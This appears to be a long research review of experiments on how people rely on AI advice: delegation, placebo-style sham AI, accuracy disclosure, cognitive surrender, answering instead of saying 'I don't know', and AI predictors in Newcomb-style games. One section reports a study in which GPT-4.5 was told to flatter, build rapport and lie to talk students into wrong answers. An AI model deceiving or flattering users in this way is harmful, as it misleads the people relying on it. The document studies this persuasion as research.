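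Depending on the group, the AI either made the best possible predictions for both crops or made systematic errors on one of them. Errors on one crop were no evidence about the AI's accuracy on the other, so they shouldn't have affected whether people delegated the other, a principle economists call choice independence. But when the AI erred on the hard crop, people delegated the easy one less, even though the AI's predictions for the easy crop were still the best available. When it erred on the easy crop, they delegated the hard one more.

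The first result fits the idea that people form a general impression of an AI and apply it everywhere, but the second doesn't, because errors on the easy crop should then have put people off too. One guess is that when an AI fails at what people can do themselves, they see it as a specialist in what they can't. People who lacked information about one task drew on what they had seen of the AI on other tasks rather than simply assuming the best, and this sometimes led them to use a good system too little.

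### Help expected from an AI described as harmful

If optimism only fills a gap in people's information, telling them that a system is bad should remove it. The main evidence against this comes from experiments with sham AI, in which researchers describe an AI system that doesn't exist, an idea borrowed from placebo trials in medicine. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), people solved word puzzles believing that an AI was adapting the interface to help them. They expected to do better with its help, and after finishing they still thought it had helped.

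In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to make some participants expect an AI to hinder rather than help them. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and had to say which of two letters it was. The researchers told one group that an AI would adjust the pace of the task to their stress levels and that it had improved earlier users' performance. They told the other group that the AI had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed, and that it was "unreliable" and "risky". Everyone did the task once with the imaginary AI switched on and once with it off.

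The two groups' expectations were not reliably different. The 64 participants estimated their score at 142 out of 200 with the AI on and 130 with it off, averaging their estimates from before and after the task. They were actually only 7 milliseconds faster and less than one percentage point more accurate with it on. Only 27 of them said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, which makes the result harder to interpret.

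Some people may not have taken in the description. Kloft and colleagues tested this in an online study with 90 participants, all of whom read the negative version. Of these, 46 had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. The other 44 answered the same questions but could continue even if they got them wrong. Those 44 expected about 20 more correct answers out of 200 with the AI on. The group that had to answer correctly expected only about 3 more, which is not a reliable difference. Much of the optimism therefore came from careless reading.

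But even participants who had shown they understood the description expected to be faster with the AI and to do somewhat better overall. Understanding that the system made people perform worse lowered their expectations only to roughly neutral or slightly above, when it should have made them pessimistic. When asked why, many participants gave reasons about AI in general. One wrote that AI models improve people's performance, "so I have no doubt that this one will do the same". Of 180 such comments, 91 expressed trust in AI or described it as a helper, and only 13 expressed distrust.

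This is good evidence that a verbal warning can fail to correct people's expectations, but it doesn't show that they will follow bad advice, because the sham AI gave no advice. High expectations don't always affect what people do. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and told them in some rounds that AI was assisting it. The students expected to do better in those rounds, but their speed, accuracy and later ratings of the mouse didn't change. The paper also cites an earlier experiment by Leffrang and Mueller, in which calling a statistical model "AI" changed people's opinion of it but not how much of its advice they took.

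### What people do with an accuracy figure

People who see an accuracy figure still have to understand it, believe it and apply it to the prediction in front of them.

To make sense of "60% accurate", a person has to compare it with the accuracy of guessing and with their own. In the lie-detection experiment, participants didn't know their own accuracy and overrated it. Their average confidence was between 60% and 66% in every group, but they were right about 35% of the time, so an AI that was right 60% of the time looked no better than they were. Submitting all its answers would have got them 60% right. Those who saw the AI's accuracy got 46%, slightly less than those who didn't.

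It is harder to tell whether people believed the figure. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked some participants to predict the AI's score before seeing its answers, and offered $1.50 for a correct prediction. Thirty of these people then read that the AI was right 20% of the time. They still switched to its answer on 23% of transcripts, and their accuracy fell by 6.7 points. They may have committed to a higher estimate and ignored the real one. The researchers had worried about a similar effect, because people tend to act in line with beliefs they have just stated.

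But a comparison group of thirty people, who also made a prediction and never saw the figure, switched on 31% of transcripts. Disclosure therefore cut switching by 7 points, almost the same as in the main experiment. Switching without disclosure was higher than it had been there, which suggests that asking people to think about how good the AI was made them rely on it more. With so few participants, this is tentative. Still, the main experiment's most encouraging result, that disclosure prevented a loss, disappeared after a small change in procedure.

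Applying the accuracy figure to a particular prediction may be the hardest part, but the experiment made it unusually easy by telling participants how often the AI was right on the five transcripts they were judging. Outside the laboratory, nobody can calculate that figure in advance, because it requires knowing the answers. A developer can publish an average over many past cases, which here would have been 56%. That average would have been accurate, but it would not have helped the people whose AI was right 20% of the time, because they already assumed it was right a little more than half the time.

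## The case that people follow AI answers they have reason to doubt

In the lie-detection experiment, people who had just read that the AI was right 20% of the time still took its answer on about one transcript in seven. High expectations of the AI can't easily explain this. Another view is that people often doubt an AI's answer, knowing the system makes mistakes, but accept it anyway, perhaps because it comes with a good argument or because checking it would take effort.

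If this view is right, accuracy figures will help less than one would hope, because people who already think the AI is unreliable learn little from them. The view is hard to test because an experimenter has to show that people doubted the answer when they accepted it, and that they wouldn't have given the same answer anyway. Three teams published relevant experiments in 2026, but none fully showed both.

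### How a bad record changed reliance

The first experiment by Jones and colleagues had three groups of students, who each had five conversations with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time with 42 students, twice with 44, and never with 37. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student. Of the 37 who had seen it give four wrong answers, 61% adopted its fifth answer.

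The researchers took the first four questions from those each student had felt most confident about, two they had got right and two they had got wrong. The always-wrong adviser therefore supported two of the student's wrong answers and tried to talk them out of two correct ones. GPT-4.5 was instructed to be casual, build rapport and lie if that helped. The conversations averaged six messages and little more than a minute.

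A second experiment repeated the first without showing students the correct answers. A third changed the final question to the one each student had answered correctly and with the most confidence, and gave half the students a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The table shows how often students adopted the adviser's answer to the final question.

| Final question | Form of advice | Correct answers shown? | Adviser right 4 times of 4 | Right 2 of 4 | Right 0 of 4 | Expected by chance |
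|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident | Conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% | about 40% |
| Least confident | Conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% | about 39% |
| Most confident, correct | Conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% | about 3% |
| Most confident, correct | Conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% | about 3% |
| Most confident, correct | Hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% | about 3% |
| Most confident, correct | Hint | No | 19% | – | 16% | about 3% |

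In the first experiment, an adviser with four right answers persuaded 55 percentage points more students than chance would predict, and one with four wrong answers persuaded 21 points more. The visible errors therefore removed more than half of the adviser's influence. This counts against the claim that doubts don't govern behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the adviser with four wrong answers still persuaded more students than chance would predict.

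Among students who disagreed with the always-wrong adviser, 56% adopted its answer in the first conversation and only 35% in the fourth. (These percentages come from small groups, because the adviser agreed with about half the students each time.) The rate then jumped to 61% on the fifth question, although the adviser's record had got worse, probably because students had been only 21% confident in their own answer to that question, compared with about 91% on the early ones. In all three experiments, students switched more often when they had initially been less sure.

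All the students also learned from the feedback that they had been wrong on two of the four questions they had felt surest about. That is a good reason for them to doubt their next answer, especially if it felt like a guess from the start, but not to prefer the answer of an adviser who has been wrong every time. Some students may have ended up with little trust in either themselves or the adviser.

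### Errors the students couldn't see

When students didn't see the correct answers, the adviser's record made no difference to how they answered the final question. They weren't necessarily indifferent to errors, because the design had removed the most obvious clue that an adviser was wrong. Every adviser agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, regardless of its accuracy. Students who couldn't check the answers could tell an adviser that was always wrong from one that was always right mainly by the quality of its arguments.

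Students noticed some of that difference. In the first conversation of the second experiment, 88% of those who disagreed with the adviser gave way when it argued for the right answer, and 54% when it argued for the wrong one. In the survey afterwards, they also rated the always-right adviser as making fewer mistakes, at 3.0 on a seven-point scale against 4.0 for the other two. But on the fifth question they followed all three advisers about equally.

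Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. They also consider that students may have been aware of its unreliability, but too weakly for it to affect their choices. Or students may have adjusted their ratings to fit how often they had followed the advice.

Either way, these students doubted the adviser only slightly. They rated their willingness to follow the always-wrong adviser in a real situation at 3.9 out of 7. Students in the first experiment, who did see the correct answers, gave the adviser with a perfect record 4.1. So the second experiment mostly shows people failing to detect errors, and provides little evidence about people who detect errors and follow the advice anyway.

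### Confident answers and bare hints

The third experiment, with 420 students, is more informative because students had a strong reason to stick to their own answers. The researchers also randomly chose which students saw the correct answers, which removes the worry that the first two experiments differed because they took place at different times.

Seeing the adviser's record raised the share of students who followed the always-right adviser from 38% to 67%, and lowered the share who followed the always-wrong one from 48% to 21%. The 67% is alarming because, after seeing four good answers, two thirds of students abandoned a correct answer they had been nearly certain of and followed the adviser instead.

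Students in the hint groups saw one message stating the supposedly correct answer, with no reasons and no chance to reply. The instructions described it as coming from "an experimental AI assistant". Over all records, 17% of students adopted the hint's answer, compared with 42% after a conversation. When the hints had been visibly wrong four times, students mostly ignored the fifth; 6% adopted its answer, a rate statistically indistinguishable from chance.

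With a conversation, the figure was 21%. Each of these groups had about fifty students, so the comparison is between roughly three people and eleven, and the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, it suggests one reason people may follow advice from a source they doubt. A student who distrusts the adviser may still find its argument convincing, and can then follow the argument without trusting the adviser.

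That is fine if the argument is a calculation the student can check, but many of the arguments relied on claims of fact. Across the team's four experiments, the AI made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which it argued for a wrong answer. Students who took the AI's record seriously should have discounted those claims too, but it's hard to discount a claim they can't check when it is part of a plausible explanation.

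Some tactics may have worked better than others. The researchers coded the conversations for features such as mathematics, analogies and appeals to authority. Among the tactics in the AI's opening message, only flattery was associated with greater success after they adjusted for how the student had begun. This is a correlation, and the researchers say that a proper test would require assigning the tactics at random.

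The 21% might also have been higher with a more persistent adviser, because GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned its assigned answer. It did so most often when it was arguing for a false answer and the student disagreed. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half of its day-ten size. The correct answer is day nine, and when GPT-4.5 was told to argue for day five, it gave up in more than half of the conversations.

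### A rating of 2.5 and a switching rate of 61%

The most striking evidence for this view comes from the first experiment. Most students followed the always-wrong adviser, but minutes later the students gave it a rating of 2.5. Jones and colleagues treat this as a gap between people's judgments and their actions. There are several reasons to think the gap is smaller than it looks.

Chance alone would account for about 40 of the 61 points. Someone who switches on a question where they have almost no opinion is overriding little judgment of their own. The experiment also paid no bonus for accuracy, so these students lost no money by being wrong.

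The ratings are also hard to compare with percentages. Students gave the adviser with a perfect record only 4.1, and 95% followed it. They gave the half-right adviser 3.9, and 80% followed it. If 2.5 seems too low for a switching rate of 61%, so does 4.1 for 95%. The ratings and the behaviour put the three advisers in the same order. Students were plainly less willing to follow any of them in "a real situation" than in a psychology experiment.

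Students also gave the rating after the fifth conversation, when they had already seen the correct answer to the fifth question. The adviser was wrong on that question for about half of them, and a student who had just followed it into another mistake would naturally rate it lower. In the survey, students also rated how likely it was that the adviser had instructions to argue for wrong answers, and the average was 5.9 out of 7. A student who believed that during the fifth conversation should have picked the opposite answer. It seems more plausible that many students came to suspect it later, perhaps because of the survey question.

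Finally, 2.5 and 61% are averages over the group, so the students who distrusted the adviser most may not be the ones who followed it. If the 39% who kept their own answer all rated it 1, the 61% who switched would have rated it about 3.5 on average, which is closer to the rating for the perfect adviser than to outright distrust.

The 61% was still significantly above the chance baseline (p = 0.007), and it came after four errors that students had seen and remembered. This is good evidence that a persuasive conversation can still influence people who are unsure, even when the adviser has a bad record, but much weaker evidence that individual students thought the adviser was probably wrong and followed it anyway.

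### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue more broadly that people often adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of both their intuition and their deliberation, which they call cognitive surrender. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep control of the judgment, as when they use a calculator. Psychologists commonly divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), and Shaw and Nave add AI as System 3. Wharton Executive Education (2026), presenting the work to managers, reports their argument that this third system now influences decisions as much as the other two. Shaw and Nave's experiments use only a few puzzles, so they can't establish a claim that general.

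The puzzles came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. Participants in the AI groups could consult ChatGPT inside the survey as much or as little as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

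The first experiment had 359 participants, 121 of whom had no access to AI. The rest consulted the AI on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Like the 61%, the 79.8% needs a baseline. Participants didn't answer before consulting the AI, so someone who would have said "ten cents" anyway counts as having followed it. There were probably many such people, because without AI, participants got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, and the AI's wrong answers were the ones people are tempted to give.

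Accuracy is a better measure of the AI's effect. It was 71.0% on puzzles where the AI was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. The wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 points over all puzzles. If it made no difference when people didn't ask for it, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they did. That is a large effect, but only a third of what one might infer from the 79.8% figure.

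It isn't clear that these people relied on the AI too much overall. Participants with access to an AI that was wrong half the time averaged 51% correct across the two kinds of puzzle, about five points more than those without it. People working alone were right less than half the time, so the AI was about as accurate as they were, and its correct answers raised their scores more than its wrong answers lowered them.

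Several studies attribute much of the variation in scores on the test to numerical or other cognitive ability rather than to a habit of reflection, according to *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), a paper proposing an alternative. Some participants who accepted a wrong answer may have been unable to work out the right one, however hard they tried. Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often, which fits this explanation as well as Shaw and Nave's own.

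The participants' confidence ratings are the hardest finding to reconcile with the idea that they had doubts. Those with access to the AI rated their confidence in their answers at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, and confidence didn't reliably fall among people who happened to get more of the faulty answers. They don't seem to have been following advice they thought was bad.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

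Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured whether people answered questions at all, whereas most experiments measure whether people end up right or wrong. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text seldom mentions such details, so a language model is likely to make up an answer, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did. Participants could decline any question by writing "I don't know" or leaving the space blank.

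In the first experiment, participants refused to answer 36% of the time when no AI was available, compared with 6% when they could consult one. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the team repeated the experiment with recorded answers. The refusal rate was then 44% without AI and 3% with it. The remaining experiments paid half of the participants for accuracy.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "Don't know" without AI | "Don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
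|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

(The numbering follows the researchers', who count the first two experiments as 1a and 1b. Experiment 2 also asked for confidence ratings after each question, which may have encouraged people to guess, and would explain why fewer of them declined.)

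People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer of them right, so the advice also replaced correct answers that some of them would otherwise have given. In experiment 2, unpaid participants' average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, much as a search engine now puts an AI summary above its results. One of the three recorded answers to a question about a cartoon turtle said that it was green, which the researchers' marking scheme accepts, but the rest were wrong, so someone who copied every answer would have been right about 6% of the time. Unpaid participants got 7% right, so most of them seem to have copied almost everything.

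### Whether these people had any reason to doubt

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants who stopped answering "I don't know" can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing this. Nobody had told them the AI was poor at these questions, they saw no correct answers as they went along, and the researchers never named the model.

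Participants could reasonably have expected the AI to do well. The team asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were then among the leading models, the same questions. All three failed on the hardest question, about which vehicle a character drives, but they were often right on the others. Someone used to such systems who would otherwise be right about 28% of the time has good reason to take the AI's answer and to stop saying "I don't know", because as far as they can tell, they now know the answer.

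The same reply applies to most of the evidence for cognitive surrender. Shaw and Nave hid the AI's faults on purpose, and most people would expect ChatGPT to solve a short arithmetic puzzle. Shaw and Nave also found that participants who reported more trust in AI were much more likely to follow its wrong answers. This finding fits better with the idea that people act on their beliefs about the AI than with the idea that their behaviour doesn't match those beliefs. However, participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so relying on the AI may have influenced their ratings.

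On this reading, participants in both sets of experiments relied on a bad AI because they thought it was good, so the results belong with the evidence about high expectations. Telling participants how accurate the AI was might well have helped.

### What payment for accuracy changed

The effects of payment are harder to explain that way. In experiments 2 to 4 by Marcoccia and colleagues, paid participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Someone who believed the AI was accurate should have consulted it at least as often when money was at stake, but paid participants consulted it less. With payment, requests fell from 5.4 of the six questions to 4.9 in experiment 2, and from 5.3 to 4.5 in experiment 3.

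They also got more answers right. In experiments 3 and 4, payment made no difference to the accuracy of people without the AI, who were right about 27% of the time either way. Among people with it, accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points. The payment can't have given them any new information about the AI. So at least some of them must have had doubts about its answers, or knowledge of their own, that they hadn't bothered to use when nothing depended on it. This is probably the best evidence in these experiments that people sometimes follow an AI despite their doubts. (A duller possibility is that some thought the bonus was for what they knew themselves, and felt that asking the AI would be cheating.)

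Most of the reliance remained even with payment. Payment closed about a third of the accuracy gap between people with and without the AI in experiments 3 and 4. With the AI, it raised the share of "don't know" responses only to 7 or 8%, compared with around 40% without the AI. Under the payment rule, the average paid participant in experiment 3 would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI and 3 cents without it. Declining every question would have cost nothing. These sums are tiny, but the basic participation fee was only 30 pence, and the team says the effect of larger stakes is unknown.

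The researchers had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but it didn't reliably do so in any of the three experiments. Payment and AI advice seem to have had separate effects, and the effect of AI advice was far larger.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which had 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. When people in this group consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, at 92% against 88%, so they hadn't become more suspicious of the AI's answers in general.

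Payment and feedback raised accuracy from 31% to 46% on the puzzles where the AI was set to be wrong. But they also raised it from 42% to 64% on the one puzzle that participants in both groups solved without AI. Faulty advice therefore left people 12 points below their unaided accuracy in the ordinary group and 19 points below it in the group with payment and feedback. The difference between those gaps could be due to chance, since each person did only one puzzle alone. People with payment and feedback tried harder at everything, but there is no sign that wrong advice harmed them less.

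By then the AI was also right only 50% of the time, while participants working alone were right 64% of the time. The feedback gave them a chance to discover this, but when they consulted the AI, they still accepted 58% of its wrong answers. Their accuracy over all the AI puzzles was 63%, so having the AI didn't improve it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

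### Why doubt might not reach the decision

The simplest explanation is that people want to save effort. Someone who mildly doubts an answer may decide that checking it isn't worth the work. The effects of payment fit this explanation well, since ten cents can make someone try harder but gives them no information about the AI. Differences between people fit it too. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who liked effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about 4 points for each standard deviation on the questionnaire. Students who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were no harder to persuade, which suggests that willingness to think through the argument mattered more than background knowledge.

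Time pressure should then make people follow wrong answers more often, because it leaves them less time to check. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The evidence is mixed. People under time pressure consulted the AI about as often as the others (50% of puzzles against 54%) and adopted its wrong answers about as often (72% against 75%). In a combined analysis of all three experiments, those under time pressure were less likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one. But they were also less accurate without any AI, so they may simply have run out of time to solve the puzzle.

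Another proposed mechanism is fluency. A well-formed, easily read answer may feel true, so readers may not feel the unease that would normally make them check it. Marcoccia and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. Fluency could help explain why conversations persuaded more students than bare hints did. But the conversations also contained reasons, replies to objections and a good deal of flattery, so the comparison doesn't isolate fluency. None of the three teams gave people the same content in more and less fluent versions.

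Marcoccia and colleagues also suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. But the AI could also lead people to answer by raising their confidence, even if their threshold stays the same. Suppose someone answers only when they are at least 40% sure. Without the AI, they are 30% sure of the uniform's colour, so they say "I don't know". When the AI gives the answer "yellow", they become 76% sure and respond. The experiments found this kind of rise in confidence.

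To show that the threshold fell, a study would have to find people answering with the AI at a level of confidence at which they would have declined without it. Too much confidence and too low a threshold call for different remedies. People who are too confident need better information about the AI, while people whose threshold is too low already have doubts and need a reason to act on them. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether people trust the AI, see less risk in committing to an answer, or don't get the feeling that would have made them pause.

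Some people who seem to ignore their doubts about an AI may be acting reasonably. Someone can believe that a chatbot gets one answer in five wrong and still accept every answer, because each one is probably right and nothing shows which ones are wrong. General doubt about a system is useful only if it helps people decide which answers to reject.

That defence doesn't cover the students who had seen four errors out of four, but a small change to the experiment could show whether they follow answers they doubt. Just before the final decision, the researchers could ask each student how likely the adviser's answer is to be right. A student who says 30% and then adopts the answer anyway would clearly be following an answer they doubt. The question might itself change what people do, as asking them to predict the AI's score may have done in the lie-detection experiment, so a comparison group would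 have to make the same decision without being asked.

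## The case that AI predictions carry authority whatever their accuracy

The explanations so far treat a prediction as information, which people may use sensibly, overrate or fail to doubt. But a prediction might also influence people's choices when they never learn what it was. Someone who believes a system already knows what they will do may feel that the matter is partly settled, and choose differently because of it. Naito and Shirado call this effect predictive binding. It happens only if the person grants the system predictive authority.

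The idea applies mainly to predictions about a person's own behaviour, such as a forecast that they will change jobs. Whether that forecast comes true depends on what the person does after reading it, which isn't the case for a forecast of the rouble.

### Newcomb's problem with an AI predictor

Naito and Shirado's money game is a small version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take only a closed box, which philosophers call one-boxing, or take both the closed box and $1,000 in plain view, which they call two-boxing. A being with an excellent record has already predicted the choice. It put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both.

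Naito and Shirado ran four studies with 1,305 people. The sure amount was $1, and the closed box held $3 or nothing. The first two studies compared an AI predictor with a random device.

| Study | What supposedly filled the closed box | Share who left the sure dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random wheel | 26% |
| 1 | AI, shown as a robot | 41% |
| 2 | Random generator | 15.3% |
| 2 | AI, with no conversation | 45% |
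| 2 | AI, after a conversation | 42% |

In the second study, GPT-4.1 had instructions to make participants feel "Understood" and "Predicted". It asked them questions for seven turns, starting with the last expensive thing they had bought. In the eighth and final turn, it described their personality and said it knew what they would do. The conversation made no detectable difference, so the words "AI system" seem to have been enough on their own.

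Across both studies, about 43% of people one-boxed with an AI and 18% with a random device. The AI label multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70), where the odds are the number of people who one-box divided by the number who don't.

Since the boxes are already filled, leaving the dollar always costs a dollar. The AI groups therefore lost an average of 43 cents per person. That is 10.7% of the $4 that two-boxers earn if the AI has predicted one-boxing for everyone, and 42.9% of the $1 they earn if it has predicted two-boxing for everyone. Some of these people would have left the dollar whatever had filled the box, so the AI label accounts for about 25 of the 43 cents.

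In the third study, 303 people imagined themselves in three situations. In one, a job seeker has finished interviewing with a company that uses AI to predict whether candidates will also interview elsewhere. The company makes offers only to candidates it predicts won't, and it has made its final decision but not announced it. An equally attractive company now offers an interview. In another, a phone company has reserved a discount for customers its AI predicts will use little data, and then offers everyone a free data coupon. In the last, a freelancing platform gives priority for a well-paid task to people it predicts will apply for no other task. Participants gave up the interview, the coupon or the extra task in 26.7% of cases with an AI prediction and 10.6% of cases without any prediction.

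People lost nothing real by giving up an imaginary coupon, so these answers are weaker evidence than the money game. They may also have been thinking of real employers, who can withdraw an offer when they hear that a candidate is still looking.

### Causal and evidential reasoning

In causal reasoning, one of the two main ways to think about the game, a person considers only what their choice can cause. If the closed box contains X dollars, taking it alone gives X and taking both boxes gives X + 1. The choice can't change X, so by this reasoning the person should take both.

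Evidential reasoning also counts what a choice reveals. If the AI is usually right about people, leaving the dollar is a sign that the AI predicted it and that the closed box is full. Philosophers disagree about which kind of reasoning is right. In a survey by Bourget and Chalmers, cited in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, about 31% of philosophers favoured one-boxing and 40% two-boxing. Naito and Shirado say they don't interpret their results as irrationality, since giving up the dollar can be rational for someone who sees the prediction and the choice as linked.

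Even evidential reasoning recommends one-boxing only if the predictor is accurate enough. Suppose it is right with probability p, whichever choice the person makes. The expected winnings are then

one box: 3p

both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

One-boxing pays more only when the AI's accuracy is above two thirds. Participants in the second study put it at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, one box is worth $1.86 and both are worth $2.14, so a person with the average belief should take both boxes on either kind of reasoning. In the classic puzzle, the hidden prize is a thousand times the sure amount, so one-boxing pays more at any accuracy above 50.05%. One-boxing is much harder to justify in this game because the hidden prize is smaller relative to the sure amount.

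The average would also be 62%, though, if 40% of participants thought the AI was right 80% of the time and the rest thought it was guessing. The 40% would then have a good evidential reason to one-box. But in that case one-boxers should have given clearly higher estimates than two-boxers, and Naito and Shirado found no reliable difference.

The survey also measured only one of the two probabilities that evidential reasoning needs, the chance that the AI would predict the choice the person had just made. Let a be the chance that the AI predicts one-boxing for someone who one-boxes, and b the chance that it predicts one-boxing for someone who takes both. In dollars, one-boxing is worth 3a and two-boxing 1 + 3b, so one-boxing pays more when a − b is above one third. A one-boxer who answers 62% has reported only a. If they think b is 20%, one-boxing is worth $1.86 to them and two-boxing $1.60.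 The low average is therefore a reason to suspect, but not proof, that many people gave up more than their own beliefs justified.

Naito and Shirado think the explanation is what they call internal coherence, a person's sense that they will do what they expect themselves to do. If the AI can foresee that expectation and the person acts on it, the act will tend to match the prediction. Of the several statistical models they fitted to the choices, the best combined causal and evidential reasoning. It gave evidential reasoning a weight of 0.68 with an AI and 0.44 with a random generator. These estimates are very imprecise, and the probability that the weight is really higher with an AI is 82.6%, which the researchers say isn't decisive. The experiments provide much stronger evidence that the label changes choices than for any explanation of why it does.

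People who scored higher on a questionnaire about understanding and using AI were more likely to one-box, which counts against simple ignorance as the explanation. People who liked taking risks were also more likely to one-box. Neither liking AI nor believing in free will made a difference.

### Whether people believed the box was already filled

Long before today's chatbots, people one-boxed in Newcomb's problem when told that a computer had made the prediction. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky attributed the predictions to a fictitious computer program, and 65% of 40 participants took only one box. Shafir and Tversky called this quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence an outcome even though they don't believe they can.

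Some people may believe that their choice can affect a prediction that has already been made. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two experiments with imaginary sums of $1,000 and $1 million. The first didn't explain how the predictor worked, and 84.8% of 99 people refused the thousand. The second included more comprehension questions and described a machine that collected information about contestants before a game show and had never been wrong in two million predictions. Only 33.7% of 92 people refused. The paper attributes the difference to the second version leaving less room for the idea that a choice can affect the earlier prediction. The comparison is rough, because the experiments recruited people from different websites and each excluded about 70% of its recruits, but it suggests that a lot of the refusals come from how people understand the set-up.

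Naito and Shirado told participants that the box's contents couldn't change and required them to pass a comprehension check. A person could pass it and still suspect that the website decides what is in the box after they click. That suspicion is a reason to leave the dollar if an "AI" is responding to their choice, but not if a random wheel sets the contents regardless of it. The suspicion could therefore produce some of the gap between the groups even if participants didn't believe the AI could predict their choices.

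Other participants may have credited the AI with a realistic ability. The robot in the first study by Naito and Shirado followed the participant's cursor with its eyes, so someone might have guessed that it was learning from the cursor. It wasn't, but this kind of prediction is possible. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* reports using people's mouse movements to predict their choices in advance with 73% accuracy. How impressive this is depends on how evenly the choices split, since always guessing the more popular one can also beat a coin toss.

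### Predictions that become accurate because people adapt

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds, and after each one they saw the AI's prediction and what they had won. For 101 of them, the AI predicted two-boxing every time, so the closed box was always empty. This prediction was right for 48.5% of them in the first round and 69.3% in the fifth. The AI's rule stayed the same, but its accuracy rose because many people who had left the dollar and won nothing began to take it.

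For the other 100, the AI always predicted one-boxing, and the share who one-boxed stayed about the same. Taking both boxes would have earned them $4 rather than $3. But someone who left the dollar every time saw five correct predictions and won $3 each time, so nothing in their experience suggested they were losing money.

Naito and Shirado describe the rise in accuracy as self-fulfilling, an idea that goes back to a 1948 essay by the sociologist Robert Merton. The rise shows that predictions can become more accurate without any added insight behind them. It is weaker evidence that predictions carry authority, because people who keep finding a box empty will learn to take the dollar whatever they think of AI.

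It also shows that an accuracy figure may reveal little about a prediction of behaviour, because a system that predicts the same thing for everybody can have a good record without any information about a particular person. The AI predicted two-boxing for everyone, so a and b were both zero and leaving the dollar was no evidence of a full box. Yet the final accuracy of 69.3% was above the two-thirds threshold, and a participant who knew it might have concluded that one-boxing now made sense.

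In the last round, 30.6% of the group with the always-empty box still left the dollar, twice the 15.3% who had done so with the random generator. Naito and Shirado present this as persistence despite repeated failure. But the 30.6% includes people who had taken both boxes in earlier rounds and seen the AI predict them correctly. The 15.3% is also an imperfect comparison, because it comes from people who played only once. And some players may have expected the AI to learn from their earlier choices and fill the box. Those who kept leaving the dollar rated the AI's accuracy above chance, which is odd if they had watched it fail each time. The result shows that feedback didn't remove the effect, but it doesn't show how many people kept leaving the dollar after seeing only errors.

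### Telling people what they will do

In the two-box game, people don't know the prediction, and their winnings depend on it. *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024) tested the opposite case, in which people see the prediction and nothing depends on it. In the study, 754 participants divided 200 points, worth £2, between themselves and a stranger. An AI trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used each person's age, education, income and similar details to predict whether they would give the stranger 0 to 50 points, 51 to 100, or more than 100. The system was real and was about 62% accurate on past data.

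On average, people who saw their prediction came no closer to the range it named, though they should have if a prediction steers people simply by existing. They gave away 31.5% of their points, compared with 35.8% among people who saw no prediction. Gorny and colleagues had expected some defiance, because people often push back when they feel something threatens their freedom. They cite a 1975 experiment by Hannah and others, who told people that a personality test had predicted which of two card designs they would pick. People went against the prediction more often when told its accuracy was medium or high than when told it was low.

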